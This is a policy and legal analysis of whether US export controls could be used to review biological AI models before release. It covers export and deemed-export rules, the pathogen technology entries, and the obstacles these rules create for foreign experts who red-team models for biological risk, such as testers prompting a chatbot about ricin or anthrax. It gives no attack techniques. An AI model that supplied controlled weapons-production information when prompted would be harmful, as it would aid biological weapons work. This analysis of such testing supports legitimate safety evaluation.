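# US export controls as a way to review biological AI models

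## What export controls do and what biological AI models are

Export controls are laws that require permission before certain goods, software or know-how go to another country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a tank for growing bacteria can be used to make vaccines or biological weapons. BIS writes the rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides on licence applications and pursues violators. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

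Biological AI models are much newer than the export control rules. They learn from protein or genome sequences to predict how biological molecules behave or to propose new ones. Most of their uses are medical or scientific, but some biosecurity researchers want an outside body to examine the most capable models before their developers release them. BIS already has binding power to stop transfers abroad, which raises the question of whether it could use that power to review these models.

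### From item to licence

Suppose a Massachusetts company makes cross-flow filters, which separate cells from the liquid they grew in, and wants to sell one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* sets out 29 steps for applying export controls, which reduce to five for an ordinary sale.

The company first asks whether the filter is subject to the EAR. Almost everything in the United States is, along with US-origin items anywhere in the world. The exceptions include items that another agency alone controls, information and software that result from fundamental research, and software or technology that is open to the public without restriction (the published exclusion). *Part 734*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that being subject to the EAR means only that BIS has jurisdiction and does not by itself create a need for a licence.

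The next step is classification. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). A filter that meets the technical description falls under 2B352. The letter shows what kind of item the entry covers: A for systems and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials such as pathogens, D for software, and E for technology, which in the EAR means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The company normally classifies its own product. It can ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must give, but if it classifies the product itself and gets it wrong, it still needs whatever licence the correct entry requires. An item that matches no entry is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

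The company then checks where the filter is going and who will get it. Each entry gives reasons for control, and a Country Chart shows which destinations need a licence for each reason. For example, according to *Biological Controls*, by the BIS officials Curtin, Johnston and Gonzalez, exporters need no licence to send items controlled through the Australia Group, an informal group of governments with common chemical and biological controls, to that group's members. Further rules about buyers and their purposes apply to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. The company may not sell even an ordinary product to a party under a BIS denial order. BIS can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company that a named transaction now needs a licence. The company may rely on what a buyer tells it, without investigating, unless it sees "red flags", such as an order that makes no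 sense for the buyer's business.

If the company needs a licence, it checks whether a licence exception applies. An exception is a standing permission in BIS's rules, for instance for some routine software updates. Exceptions generally do not override the rules on denied parties or weapons work.

When no exception applies, the company must apply for a licence or drop the sale. If the company applies, BIS grants or refuses the licence. It reviews applications case by case for some items and destinations, and starts from a presumption of denial for others.

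### Export, reexport and deemed export

Under the EAR, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States. Shipping the filter to a customer in Spain is an export, and so is emailing the customer the filter's construction drawings.

A reexport happens when an item subject to the EAR moves from one foreign country to another. If the Spanish customer sells the filter to a laboratory in Egypt, the customer has to work out whether US law requires a licence, because the filter is still under US jurisdiction.

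A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's country. An engineer at the filter company who shows unpublished construction drawings to an Indian colleague on a work visa makes a deemed export to India. She needs a licence if sending the same drawings to India would need one. The rule would not apply if the colleague held a US green card. If he had become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom, the release would count as an export to the United Kingdom, because the most recent citizenship or permanent residence governs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* cover several such cases. The same reasoning applies to releases abroad. In an example from the University of Pittsburgh, an Irish university that lawfully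 received American technology might need a further licence before releasing it to a Russian student in Ireland.

The deemed-export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. The rule also applies only to releases of information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* explains that a foreign researcher does not receive controlled technology merely by handling a controlled pathogen or learning to operate a controlled machine. However, a university that sends a controlled pathogen to a partner abroad cannot rely on the exclusion for fundamental research, because that exclusion covers only technology and software.

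### Biological AI models

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and biologists write them as strings of letters. They write DNA as a string too, using only four letters. This is why methods built for human language work so well on both. A protein language model learns patterns in known protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and it can then score mutations or write new sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how one such model, ProGen, produced working lysozymes (enzymes that attack bacterial cell walls) that performed about as well as natural ones, although some shared as little as 31 per cent of their sequence with a natural protein.

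Structure predictors take a protein's amino-acid sequence and predict the three-dimensional shape it folds into, which largely determines what the protein can do. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Generative design tools work in the other direction, from a desired function to a molecule. For example, a user of RFdiffusion can specify a target that a protein should bind, and the tool generates a structure to fit. AlphaProteo, another such tool, produced binders for seven target proteins. In laboratory tests, they bound 3 to 300 times as tightly as binders from earlier methods.

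Genome models work on DNA and handle far longer sequences. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters from all domains of life, and it can generate sequences of a million letters. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of those genomes yielded viable phages. Chan and colleagues also note that Evo 2's longer sequences preserve the large-scale organisation of real genomes poorly, and that one group found its viable phage genomes closely resemble known ones.

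These categories overlap. ESM3, for example, is a protein language model that also handles structure and design.

General chatbots differ from biological AI models in their inputs and outputs. Even a chatbot trained on a lot of biology text takes questions in English and answers in English, so its developer can train it to decline dangerous requests. A genome model takes DNA and returns DNA. Chan and colleagues write that biological models have no representation of intent and cannot refuse requests, so safety depends mostly on outside measures such as controlling who gets access.

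Biological models can also cost far less to train than large language models. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues estimated that RoseTTAFold, a popular structure predictor, would cost about $10,000 to train, against a reported $63 million for GPT-4. Academic laboratories and start-ups can afford that, and many make their work freely available. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The analysts who made that count also examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. Of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open.

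The distinction between chatbots and biological models is becoming less clear because agents built on chatbots can now operate specialist tools. One such agent, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. A rule that covered only models trained on biological data would miss a chatbot that uses one of those models.

The case for review before release starts with two risks described in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Chatbots could make it easier for people to find the information they need to use a known agent, and future design tools could help someone make a more harmful one or evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Release is also hard to undo, because once a developer publishes a model's weights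 (the learned numbers that, with the code, make up the working system), nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it. As of 2026, the evidence for the danger is mixed. Researchers have shown that protein-design tools can produce variants of proteins of concern that suppliers' screening software missed, although revised software then caught many more of them. Others have partly restored abilities that developers had tried to keep out of a model by excluding human-infecting viruses from its training data. But Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. The controlled trials they collect tested how much chatbots help people, so they are only indirect evidence about design tools. In one trial with 153 novices, using mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve performance on laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study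 of tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Some analysts argue that such trials understate the risk because they overemphasize hands-on skill. The worry about design tools is mostly about future systems. CSIS, writing after the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, judged that designing novel dangerous organisms easily was considerably beyond the systems of that time.

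### What a licence reaches

Curtin and colleagues write that BIS's biological controls have traditionally targeted weapons agents, their genetic elements and the equipment that produces them. A biological AI model is none of these, and in 2023 Moulange and colleagues judged it unclear how the export rules apply to biological design tools.

An export licence governs the transfer of a model to foreign persons and foreign places. Under Part 734 of the EAR, giving software to another American inside the United States is not an export, even if the software is on the control list. A developer can therefore train a model, run it and sell it to American customers without a licence, so long as no controlled technology or source code reaches a foreign person. However, the EAR also forbid US persons to support certain weapons projects, whether through exports, services or financing, even if the software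 involved is public. This prohibition concerns what a person does for a weapons programme and does not require a developer to show that a model is safe.

Under Part 732, a licence requirement depends solely on classification, destination, end user, end use and the conduct of US persons. A model's ability to design something harmful therefore matters only if BIS has written that ability into an entry on the control list, or if it bears on one of the other four factors.

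A review requires someone to examine the model and have the power to say no, but an export control can restrict a model without anyone examining it. If BIS lists a type of model and its developer decides not to export the weights, the control has had its effect, though no official has learned what the model can do. The same is true if the developer concludes that the model falls outside the entry, or that an exception covers the transfer, since exporters make both judgements themselves. A developer can ask BIS to classify a model, but the agency then decides only which classification number applies. BIS can refuse when someone applies for a licence, but the application describes a transaction, with a particular item, recipient and purpose, so BIS could refuse it because of the recipient's country without running the model.

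CSIS recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce Department office, evaluate leading biological design tools. By testing a model, CAISI's scientists would learn far more about it than a licensing officer could from a form, but the recommendation would not give them the power to block its release.

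## The pathogen technology entries and whether they reach AI models

Four entries on the Commerce Control List deal with dangerous pathogens and toxins. ECCN 1C351 covers the agents themselves, and 1C353 covers their genetic material. 1E001 covers the know-how for developing or producing them, and 1E351 covers the know-how for disposing of them. None mentions AI. However, the EAR call this know-how "technology" and define it broadly, and some lawyers argue that the definition already includes the output of AI models. If they are right, BIS could require licences for some biological models, or for some of their outputs, without making a new rule.

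### What the entries cover

1C351 lists pathogens and toxins by name. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) has 59 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 22 for toxins and two for fungi. They include Ebola viruses, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. 1C351 covers pathogens as isolated live cultures, whether natural, enhanced or modified, and toxins as isolated preparations. It applies to any amount and includes weakened strains. Vaccines have a separate entry, 1C991, with lighter controls.

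1C353 covers modified organisms that contain certain genes, and "genetic elements" that code for them. For a listed virus, any gene specific to that virus counts, even a harmless one. For a listed bacterium or fungus, the gene must also pose a significant health hazard or be able to make an organism better at causing disease. Genes for listed toxins also count. BIS's examples of genetic elements include genomes, plasmids (small rings of DNA) and synthetic DNA. These are all physical, so a DNA sequence on a screen is probably not a genetic element, though it may be information about how to make one.

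Because both entries identify toxins by name, they can miss dangerous ones. Neosaxitoxin, a nerve toxin that causes much the same symptoms as saxitoxin, was not listed until December 2024, though saxitoxin already was. The Australia Group agreed to add it in 2023, and BIS followed in the 2024 rule. A toxin invented with an AI model would also be unlisted at first, unless it was close enough to a listed toxin to count as a version of it. Some modified biological agents fall under the State Department's munitions rules, which are separate from the EAR.

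1E001 covers technology for developing or producing the items in 1C351 and 1C353, along with many non-biological materials. 1E351 covers disposal technology, so it has little bearing on models that design or predict molecules. Neither entry covers technology for using a pathogen.

Entry 1E001 covers both development and production, but the part of the EAR that sets out the licence requirement mentions only production and disposal. This mismatch could matter for design tools, because an exporter could argue that know-how for designing a modified virus, as opposed to growing one, needs no licence under the chemical and biological controls. The licence table inside 1E001 supports the opposite reading, since it applies those controls to technology for any item in 1C351 or 1C353.

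### The meaning of "technology" and "required"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts information as technology only if it is necessary for work such as development, production, use or repair. The information can take any form, including speech, drawings, formulae and tables. BIS also lists "models", but alongside blueprints, plans and diagrams, so the word probably refers to engineering models. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) made explicit that information that does not meet the definition is outside the EAR.

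1E001 covers technology only if it is "required" for a listed item, under the General Technology Note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774*. Required technology is only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list.

BIS explains "required" technology with an imaginary product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A company can make a 399 MHz version using manufacturing methods A, B and C, and can reach 400 MHz by adding methods D and E. Only D and E are "required" technology, because A, B and C, though also used to make the controlled product, don't get it to 400 MHz on their own.

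A virus has no such number. For items that BIS describes in words, the test depends on what kind of item it is. BIS gives the example of military aircraft, where any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use is "required", however minor. By analogy, technology is required for Marburg virus if it is peculiar to making that virus. Ordinary methods of growing cells, which laboratories use for many purposes, would not qualify.

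Technology with a peaceful use can still meet the definition of "required". Required technology may serve several products, and under the General Technology Note it remains controlled even when someone uses it for a product with lighter controls. 1E001 does not cover vaccine technology as such, but a company may still need a licence to send information abroad for vaccine work if that information is peculiar to producing a listed virus.

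BIS proposed a definition of "peculiarly responsible" in 2015 and asked for public comment, but it left the phrase out of the definitions it adopted in 2016, so the meaning remains vague. The best clue is in a note to the definition of "specially designed", which also uses the phrase. In that note, BIS considers a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal that could in principle set off an explosive. BIS concludes that the opener is not specially designed for detonation because its range and coding fall short of what detonating equipment usually needs. Equipment with the range and coding needed would have a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the controlled function. So a tool does not meet the standard just because someone could put it to a controlled use.

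### Applying the test to weights and outputs

The weights of a general protein model almost certainly fall outside 1E001. Such a model is trained on proteins of every kind and is as useful for work on a detergent enzyme as on a toxin, which makes it comparable to methods A, B and C, or to the garage door opener. It is also hard to call the weights necessary, because scientists can produce listed agents without them.

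Required technology is only the portion that is peculiarly responsible, and a general model has no obvious portion of that kind, because whatever it has learned about ricin is spread through the same weights as everything else. This would still be true if a general model became so capable that it could redesign a listed toxin when no other tool could, though it would then look more like methods D and E.

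The position is less clear for a model that a laboratory has tuned on its own unpublished data about a listed pathogen. If the data show how changes to a listed virus alter its behaviour, and the tuned model can predict the effects of untried changes, then the tuning has added an ability specific to that virus. That ability could well be peculiarly responsible for a modified version of the virus. If the laboratory keeps the tuning in a separate file, as developers sometimes do, one can even point to the relevant portion.

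Whether 1E001 covers the tuned model depends largely on what the model does. If it only recognises the virus in patient samples, 1E001 does not cover it, because it does not help anyone develop or produce the virus. The case for coverage is much stronger if the model predicts which changes the virus would tolerate.

It is also unclear whether weights are the kind of thing these entries cover. A scientist who opened the file would see only numbers and would learn nothing about the virus without running the model. Object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes, is a partial parallel. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about a June 2026 order restricting two of Anthropic's models, uses this parallel to argue that using a model remotely does not release its technology. But the essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights probably does. *A Kill Switch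 for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) goes further and calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. Both pieces are about general-purpose models, and neither considers 1E001.

Weights might instead count as software, which the EAR define as a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium. In that case 1E001 would not cover them, because it applies only to technology. The chemical and biological licence requirements, as BIS set them out in 2023, list software only for chemical plants, gas monitors and DNA synthesisers. A tuned model that designs virus variants would not obviously match any of these. It is therefore doubtful that the controls cover the tuned weights, though a careful exporter could not rule it out.

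The unpublished data are a much easier case. If they explain how to produce or alter the virus, they are technology in the ordinary sense, whether or not anyone trains a model on them. The rule may not apply if the laboratory is doing fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Otherwise the laboratory may need a licence to send the data abroad. Perhaps the best argument for reading 1E001 to include model weights is that it would be strange if the laboratory could avoid this requirement by putting the same information into weights first.

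A model output fits the definition of technology better than weights do, because it is information that someone can read. If a chatbot gives a user an unpublished, workable method that is peculiar to producing a listed toxin, that answer very likely falls under 1E001. General advice about growing bacteria does not, because it is not peculiar to any listed agent. A summary of a textbook chapter also falls outside the entry, because the EAR exclude published information.

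Outputs from genome and protein models are harder to classify. If a model writes the sequence of a gene specific to a listed virus, it has produced a design for something that 1C353 covers, and that design looks like information for developing the item. But many designs fail in the laboratory, and it is odd to call a sequence that does not work necessary for making something. 1C351 also does not specify how far a redesigned toxin can depart from the natural one and still count as the listed toxin. A designed protein can differ widely from natural ones and still work, as some of ProGen's enzymes did. BIS would need biologists to settle such cases, and so would any company classifying its own outputs.

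### The argument that outputs are already controlled

The Law Reform Institute argues in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, that export controls already cover some outputs of today's chatbots. Its argument starts from the legal definitions, which depend on what information contains and not where it came from. A schematic for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether it appears in a leaked document or a chatbot's reply. Both the EAR and the State Department's munitions rules would cover the schematic if an engineer drew it, and neither exempts schematics generated by AI.

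The Institute also tested publicly available models from four leading US developers, working with an expert who had previously classified items for the State Department. They asked the models about several categories of military items on the department's Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

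These results are suggestive but provide little evidence about pathogens. The Institute did not disclose which categories it tested, to avoid giving people a guide to evading the rules, so readers cannot tell whether any involved biology. The tests used general chatbots, not biological models, and applied the munitions rules, while 1E001 has its own definitions. Nobody built any of the items to check whether the information was accurate. The Institute describes the work as a proof of concept, not a measurement of how much controlled information the models can produce.

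Rozenshtein makes a similar argument about the EAR, using cyberattacks as his example. He writes that if software for attacking computers is a controlled item, then information necessary to develop it is arguably technology, even when a model supplies it. This theory is useful to the government because it applies to the model's answer, which plainly reaches the user, whereas lawyers disagree about whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received any of the model's own technology.

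The Institute gives three reasons why the exclusion for published information will not always cover a model's outputs, though it accepts that many of them restate public information. A model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce something that no source contained. Some of its training data may not have met the legal standard for publication. And an answer to one person's prompt is not itself a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

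The argument about new combinations is most relevant to biology, because the purpose of a design tool is to produce new sequences. A chatbot that explains a known toxin is usually repeating the literature, while a protein model that proposes a new variant of the toxin goes beyond it. However, many biological models are trained on data from open databases, and a user may not be able to tell whether a given sequence is already in one.

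The argument that general tools are not "required" for a listed agent is a strong defence for the weights of a general model, but it does not cover the model's outputs. Under the Institute's theory, BIS would judge each answer by its content, so a model whose weights are not controlled could still produce one controlled answer among thousands of harmless ones.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay raises two objections to using the theory against a whole model. First, BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer that no user has requested is only potential access. Second, the June 2026 order named Anthropic's models but not the controlled items their outputs would help anyone make. The second problem would be easier to fix in biology, since 1C351 already lists controlled items by name. BIS could say it was concerned about technology for producing particular toxins,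 but it would still have to explain how concern about some answers justified restricting all of them.

In *Just Security*, the Institute reported that neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which postdates the June 2026 order, still called it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a user abroad. A developer can ask BIS to classify a model's weights, but not outputs the model has yet to produce.

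### Who exports an output

If a model's output is controlled technology, the exporter under the EAR is broadly the person in the United States with authority to decide on and control sending it. The foreign user who types the prompt receives the information, so cannot be the exporter. The Just Security article concludes that the best candidate is the company that built the model and gives users access to it. The company chooses the safeguards, decides who can use the model and can shut the service down.

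That company could be liable without knowing it had done anything wrong, because civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent. Even if a user had tricked its model into answering, the company would not automatically be excused. The Institute points out that companies cannot easily protect themselves. Classifying a piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the answer also depends on the user's location and nationality, which users can lie about. A company could block whole subjects, but that would also block a lot of legitimate research.

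This analysis assumes that one company both develops and runs the model. The Institute leaves aside open-weight models, which are common in biology. If an American scientist downloads a protein model, runs it on her own computer and emails the results to a colleague in China, she, not the developer, sends the information abroad. The developer may never learn that she used the model. When a university runs another group's model on a public website, the university seems the more natural exporter because it controls access.

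Export controls can also apply inside an AI company, because a foreign employee who gets controlled information out of an unreleased model may have received a deemed export. The Institute recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. For an AI company, such a plan would include logs of how staff use the model, checks on who has access, training and regular audits. Outside experts who test models for biological risk face a similar problem.

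This gives companies a reason to monitor what their models write. But a company that filtered out answers that might require a licence would not need to apply for one, so BIS would not learn what the model could do without the filter.

### Licences after December 2023

If a developer decides that its tuned model falls under 1E001, whether it needs a licence depends on the destination. Until December 2023, the items in 1C351, 1C353, 1E001 and 1E351 that are subject to biological controls needed a licence for every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) ended that requirement for most of them when the destination is a member of the Australia Group, which had 43 members at the time, including the United States.

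BIS explained that every member has effective export controls, with comparable licence requirements. It also reported that in 2021 it approved about 1,000 applications to send these items and plant pathogens to member countries and refused none. BIS expected the change to eliminate about 1,000 applications a year and free its staff to look at riskier destinations.

Under the change, the developer of a model covered by 1E001 could normally send the weights to a laboratory in Germany or Japan without a licence, so no official would review the transfer beforehand. The developer and the German laboratory would each still need a licence to send the weights to China.

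Ricin and saxitoxin are exceptions because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Technology for producing either toxin needs a licence for every destination, including Canada. If 1E001 does apply to tuned weights, a model tuned on unpublished ricin data could need a licence to go to Canada, while a model tuned on unpublished Ebola data would not, regardless of which model is more capable.

BIS's reason for trusting other members is also weaker for models than for pathogens. Members have agreed on a common list of pathogens, so German and American officials will treat a live culture in much the same way. Members have also agreed to control the related technology, but they may not all interpret "technology" to include model weights. If Germany did not, a model could leave the United States without a licence and then be subject to no German control, although US reexport rules would still bind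 the laboratory that held it.

The same distinction between countries applies to deemed exports. A company in Boston could share the Ebola-tuned weights with a visiting German researcher without a licence, but it would probably need one to share them with a visiting Chinese researcher.

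## Foreign experts who test AI models for biological risk

To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to try to get that help from it. If they succeed, the answer may be controlled technology, and their employer may need a licence before a foreign colleague can read it. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons can therefore hinder tests of whether AI models help people make them. Bloomfield is a law professor at Fordham University. Khawam and Schnabel are former State Department lawyers at the Law Reform Institute, which argued in *Just Security* that export controls already cover some model outputs.

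Export controls conflict with testing for biological risk because many leading biosecurity experts are foreign. Researchers at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom wrote a paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix them. AI companies also hire outside evaluators and work with the UK government's AI institute. A licence to share controlled material with foreign experts can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. A company can delay the model's release, keep foreigners out of the tests, or share the material without a licence and risk breaking the law.

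### One round of tests

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing a chatbot before release. A Canadian employee writes prompts, a British employee runs tests designed by an outside American firm, and an Indian academic at a US university analyses the results. None has a green card. The first two roles are examples from the article, and the third adapts its example of an academic from the European Union.

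The Canadian expert begins with short questions about the biology of dangerous pathogens. If the questions and answers only repeat what is in textbooks and journals, the company can share them with anyone as published information. Its confidential prompts and test results generally don't count as published, but sharing them requires a licence only if they contain controlled technology.

She then asks the model how to make ricin. The model's answer, unlike her own questions, might release technology to her, and so might an unpublished protocol that an American colleague gives her for checking it. If either contains technology for producing ricin, the company needs a licence to show it to her or to its British and Indian testers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons* makes no exception for Canada or any other country.

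Her next prompts are about growing Nipah virus. The company can share production technology for Nipah with all three testers without a licence because their countries belong to the Australia Group. India joined in January 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) recorded in an amendment to the EAR, so an Indian citizen should get the same treatment as a Canadian.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this treatment of Australia Group members covers many situations, and may be enough for a company whose foreign staff come mainly from those countries. The BIS controls are therefore an obstacle mainly for tests involving ricin or saxitoxin and for experts from outside the group. A licence exception also lets companies share some technology with foreign government agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefence. This might cover some joint testing with a government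 institute, but only for that government's official use.

The British employee's tests are harder to manage. The outside firm has written prompts that reveal ways to turn anthrax spores into a weapon, and these may fall under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, along with "technical data", the information required to design, make or operate them. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the firm would need State Department authorisation to share such data with almost any foreign person. Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia have some ITAR exemptions, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents. The British employee therefore has no advantage over the Indian academic, and even an informal conversation could count as an export.

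A single conversation with the model can fall under both sets of rules. A tester might first ask how to grow anthrax bacteria, which the company can normally discuss with all three testers without a licence, and then ask how to weaponise the spores. The company needs permission before it releases controlled information, but nobody knows in advance what the model will write. If the British employee is running the test, he may be the first person to read an answer he wasn't authorised to see.

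The Indian academic then receives the results. A table of scores probably contains no controlled information, since it doesn't explain how to make anything. Full transcripts might, and he may need them to judge whether the model's answers would work. If the transcripts include the ricin answers, the company needs a BIS licence, and if they include the anthrax prompts, it probably needs authorisation from the State Department. The same problem can arise when engineers improve the model's safeguards, because they may need examples of the answers they want to block.

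Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A company could arrange these for its permanent staff well before a new model is ready, which weakens the argument about timing. Such authorisations would help less if the company needed to bring in a new specialist after a surprising result.

Bloomfield and colleagues write about general chatbots, but tests of biological AI models could raise similar problems. University scientists who test a protein model can often rely on the exclusion for fundamental research because they intend to publish. But if they find that the model can design a more dangerous toxin and agree with a sponsor to keep the details secret, they could lose the exclusion and no longer be free to share the result with foreign colleagues.

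### The ban on assisting weapons work

An American tester who shares nothing with foreigners may still worry about section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what US persons do anywhere in the world. *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the section's text in the government's online eCFR, prohibits US persons from giving "support" to the design, development or production of biological weapons unless they have a BIS licence. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS will refuse an application if the support would contribute materially to a weapon.

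An earlier, narrower version of the ban, reproduced by the legal website LegalFix, covered work that a person knew "will directly assist" in making or using biological weapons. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directed the President to control US persons' activities connected with such weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out that instruction in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021).

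The current wording worries red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Suppose an American red-teamer gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. She knows what the answer describes, and a weapon-maker could benefit from it. The section also covers design, so she might fear that she has helped to design a weapon, an offence for which she could go to prison.

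Bloomfield and colleagues say she should have nothing to fear, because testing an AI system is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, and good-faith efforts to prevent misuse should not count as assistance. This seems the better reading, since the section forbids support for someone's weapons work and nobody is making a weapon in an internal test. But BIS has not written this distinction into the section, and a cautious employer may not want its staff to rely on it.

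Broad wording is also useful. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that BIS's long-standing "catch-all" controls can address some threats from AI. These controls depend on what a person knows about the purpose of a transfer, so they can cover a model that isn't on the control list. If BIS wrote a loose exemption for testing, someone helping a weapons programme could claim to be a red-teamer.

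A company can already ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an advisory opinion on how the Export Administration Regulations apply to its tests. BIS warns that these opinions do not bind it to issue a licence later. BIS also could not settle the whole question, because section 744.6 does not apply where another department already requires a licence. The company would first have to work out whether its tests fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

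### The request from OpenAI and the proposed safe harbour

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have BIS and the State Department issue general authorisations for AI safety work, or confirm that companies did not need them (Lehane, 2025). The request covered exports and deemed exports in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive" fields. Either step would let companies test models with vetted staff without a long licensing process.

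Bloomfield and colleagues cite the request as a sign that export controls cause difficulties for AI companies. It is useful evidence, since their article gives no example of a company delaying or cutting short a test over export rules. Lehane's letter doesn't describe one either, and consists mostly of requests for federal support and lighter regulation. The legal risk is clear enough, but it is hard to tell how much testing it has prevented.

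The authors propose two remedies. First, both agencies should publish guidance that explains which licences suit evaluators, promises fast answers to their applications and confirms that good-faith testing does not need a licence under section 744.6. Second, BIS should create a licence exception for biosecurity testing, and the State Department a matching exemption. Together these would form a safe harbour that lets approved organisations work with foreign specialists without applying each time. The authors suggest limiting it to people from low-risk countries and to organisations that screen their staff, keep records of their evaluations for the government and undergo regular audits. Of these conditions, OpenAI's request mentioned only vetted staff.

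The State Department's exemption would probably make more difference than BIS's licence exception. Most testers from low-risk countries can already receive most of the relevant BIS-controlled technology without a licence, so a BIS exception limited to those countries would mainly help with ricin and saxitoxin. But under the ITAR, even a British tester has no general exemption for biological technical data. A BIS exception also would not solve the problem with section 744.6, because licence exceptions do not apply to that section's ban on weapons support. BIS would need to issue guidance on the ban or amend the section.

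The proposed exception's record-keeping condition would benefit BIS by letting it review many test results that companies can now keep to themselves.

The authors also acknowledge that export controls can encourage testing. A developer that may be liable for what its chatbot tells foreign users has a reason to find and block controlled answers before release. But Section 744.6 may discourage testing, since it applies to help that a person *knows* may benefit weapons work, and testing can give a developer that knowledge. The authors want the agencies to make testing easier without removing companies' incentive to do it, so they would not simply exempt AI companies from liability for what their models write.

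### Responses by late 2026

Neither BIS nor the State Department appears to have issued the proposed guidance or safe harbour by late 2026. The Commerce Department has shown that it can quickly exempt foreign staff from a licence requirement, but it did so for one company. After a June 2026 order restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Anthropic cut off access for its own foreign employees, including any who were testing the models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the department sent a second letter two weeks later that exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and those of certain trusted partners, for one of the two models.

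The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. That left open what foreign testers at other companies may see and how the rules on controlled information apply to test results. In July, Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* still called for the government to publish a framework for vetting foreign staff with sensitive access. A presidential memorandum from early June had mentioned help with vetting staff, but only as one form of assistance that security agencies might offer AI companies.

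BIS issued a large AI rule in November 2026, but the changes highlighted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concern advanced chips and data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* lists an October report about a proposal to ease the State Department's defence export controls. The change would help evaluators only if it covered biological technical data.

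The lack of an exemption would matter more if BIS began to review biological models, because it would need test results to judge what a model can do. *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) argues that the government is not equipped to run biosecurity evaluations for a large number of models. It proposes that CAISI set standards and that accredited outside evaluators do much of the testing. CSIS wants CAISI to lead tests with support from AI safety institutes in other countries. Both approaches could involve foreign experts, so BIS might have to exempt the experts it relied on from its own licence requirements. It could not exempt them from the ITAR, so it would still need the State Department's help when a test produced information about weaponising an agent.

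## The two biotechnology listings: gene design software and laboratory instruments

Two other entries on the Commerce Control List are more closely related to biological AI than the pathogen entries are. BIS added ECCN 2D352 in October 2021 to control software for machines that make DNA. In January 2025 it added ECCN 3A069 for laboratory instruments that produce data useful for training biological models. A model that designs genes is related to both entries, because it is trained on laboratory data and its users need a DNA-making machine to make the genes it designs. Neither entry mentions AI models, but each suggests a way BIS might control one.

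### Software for machines that make DNA

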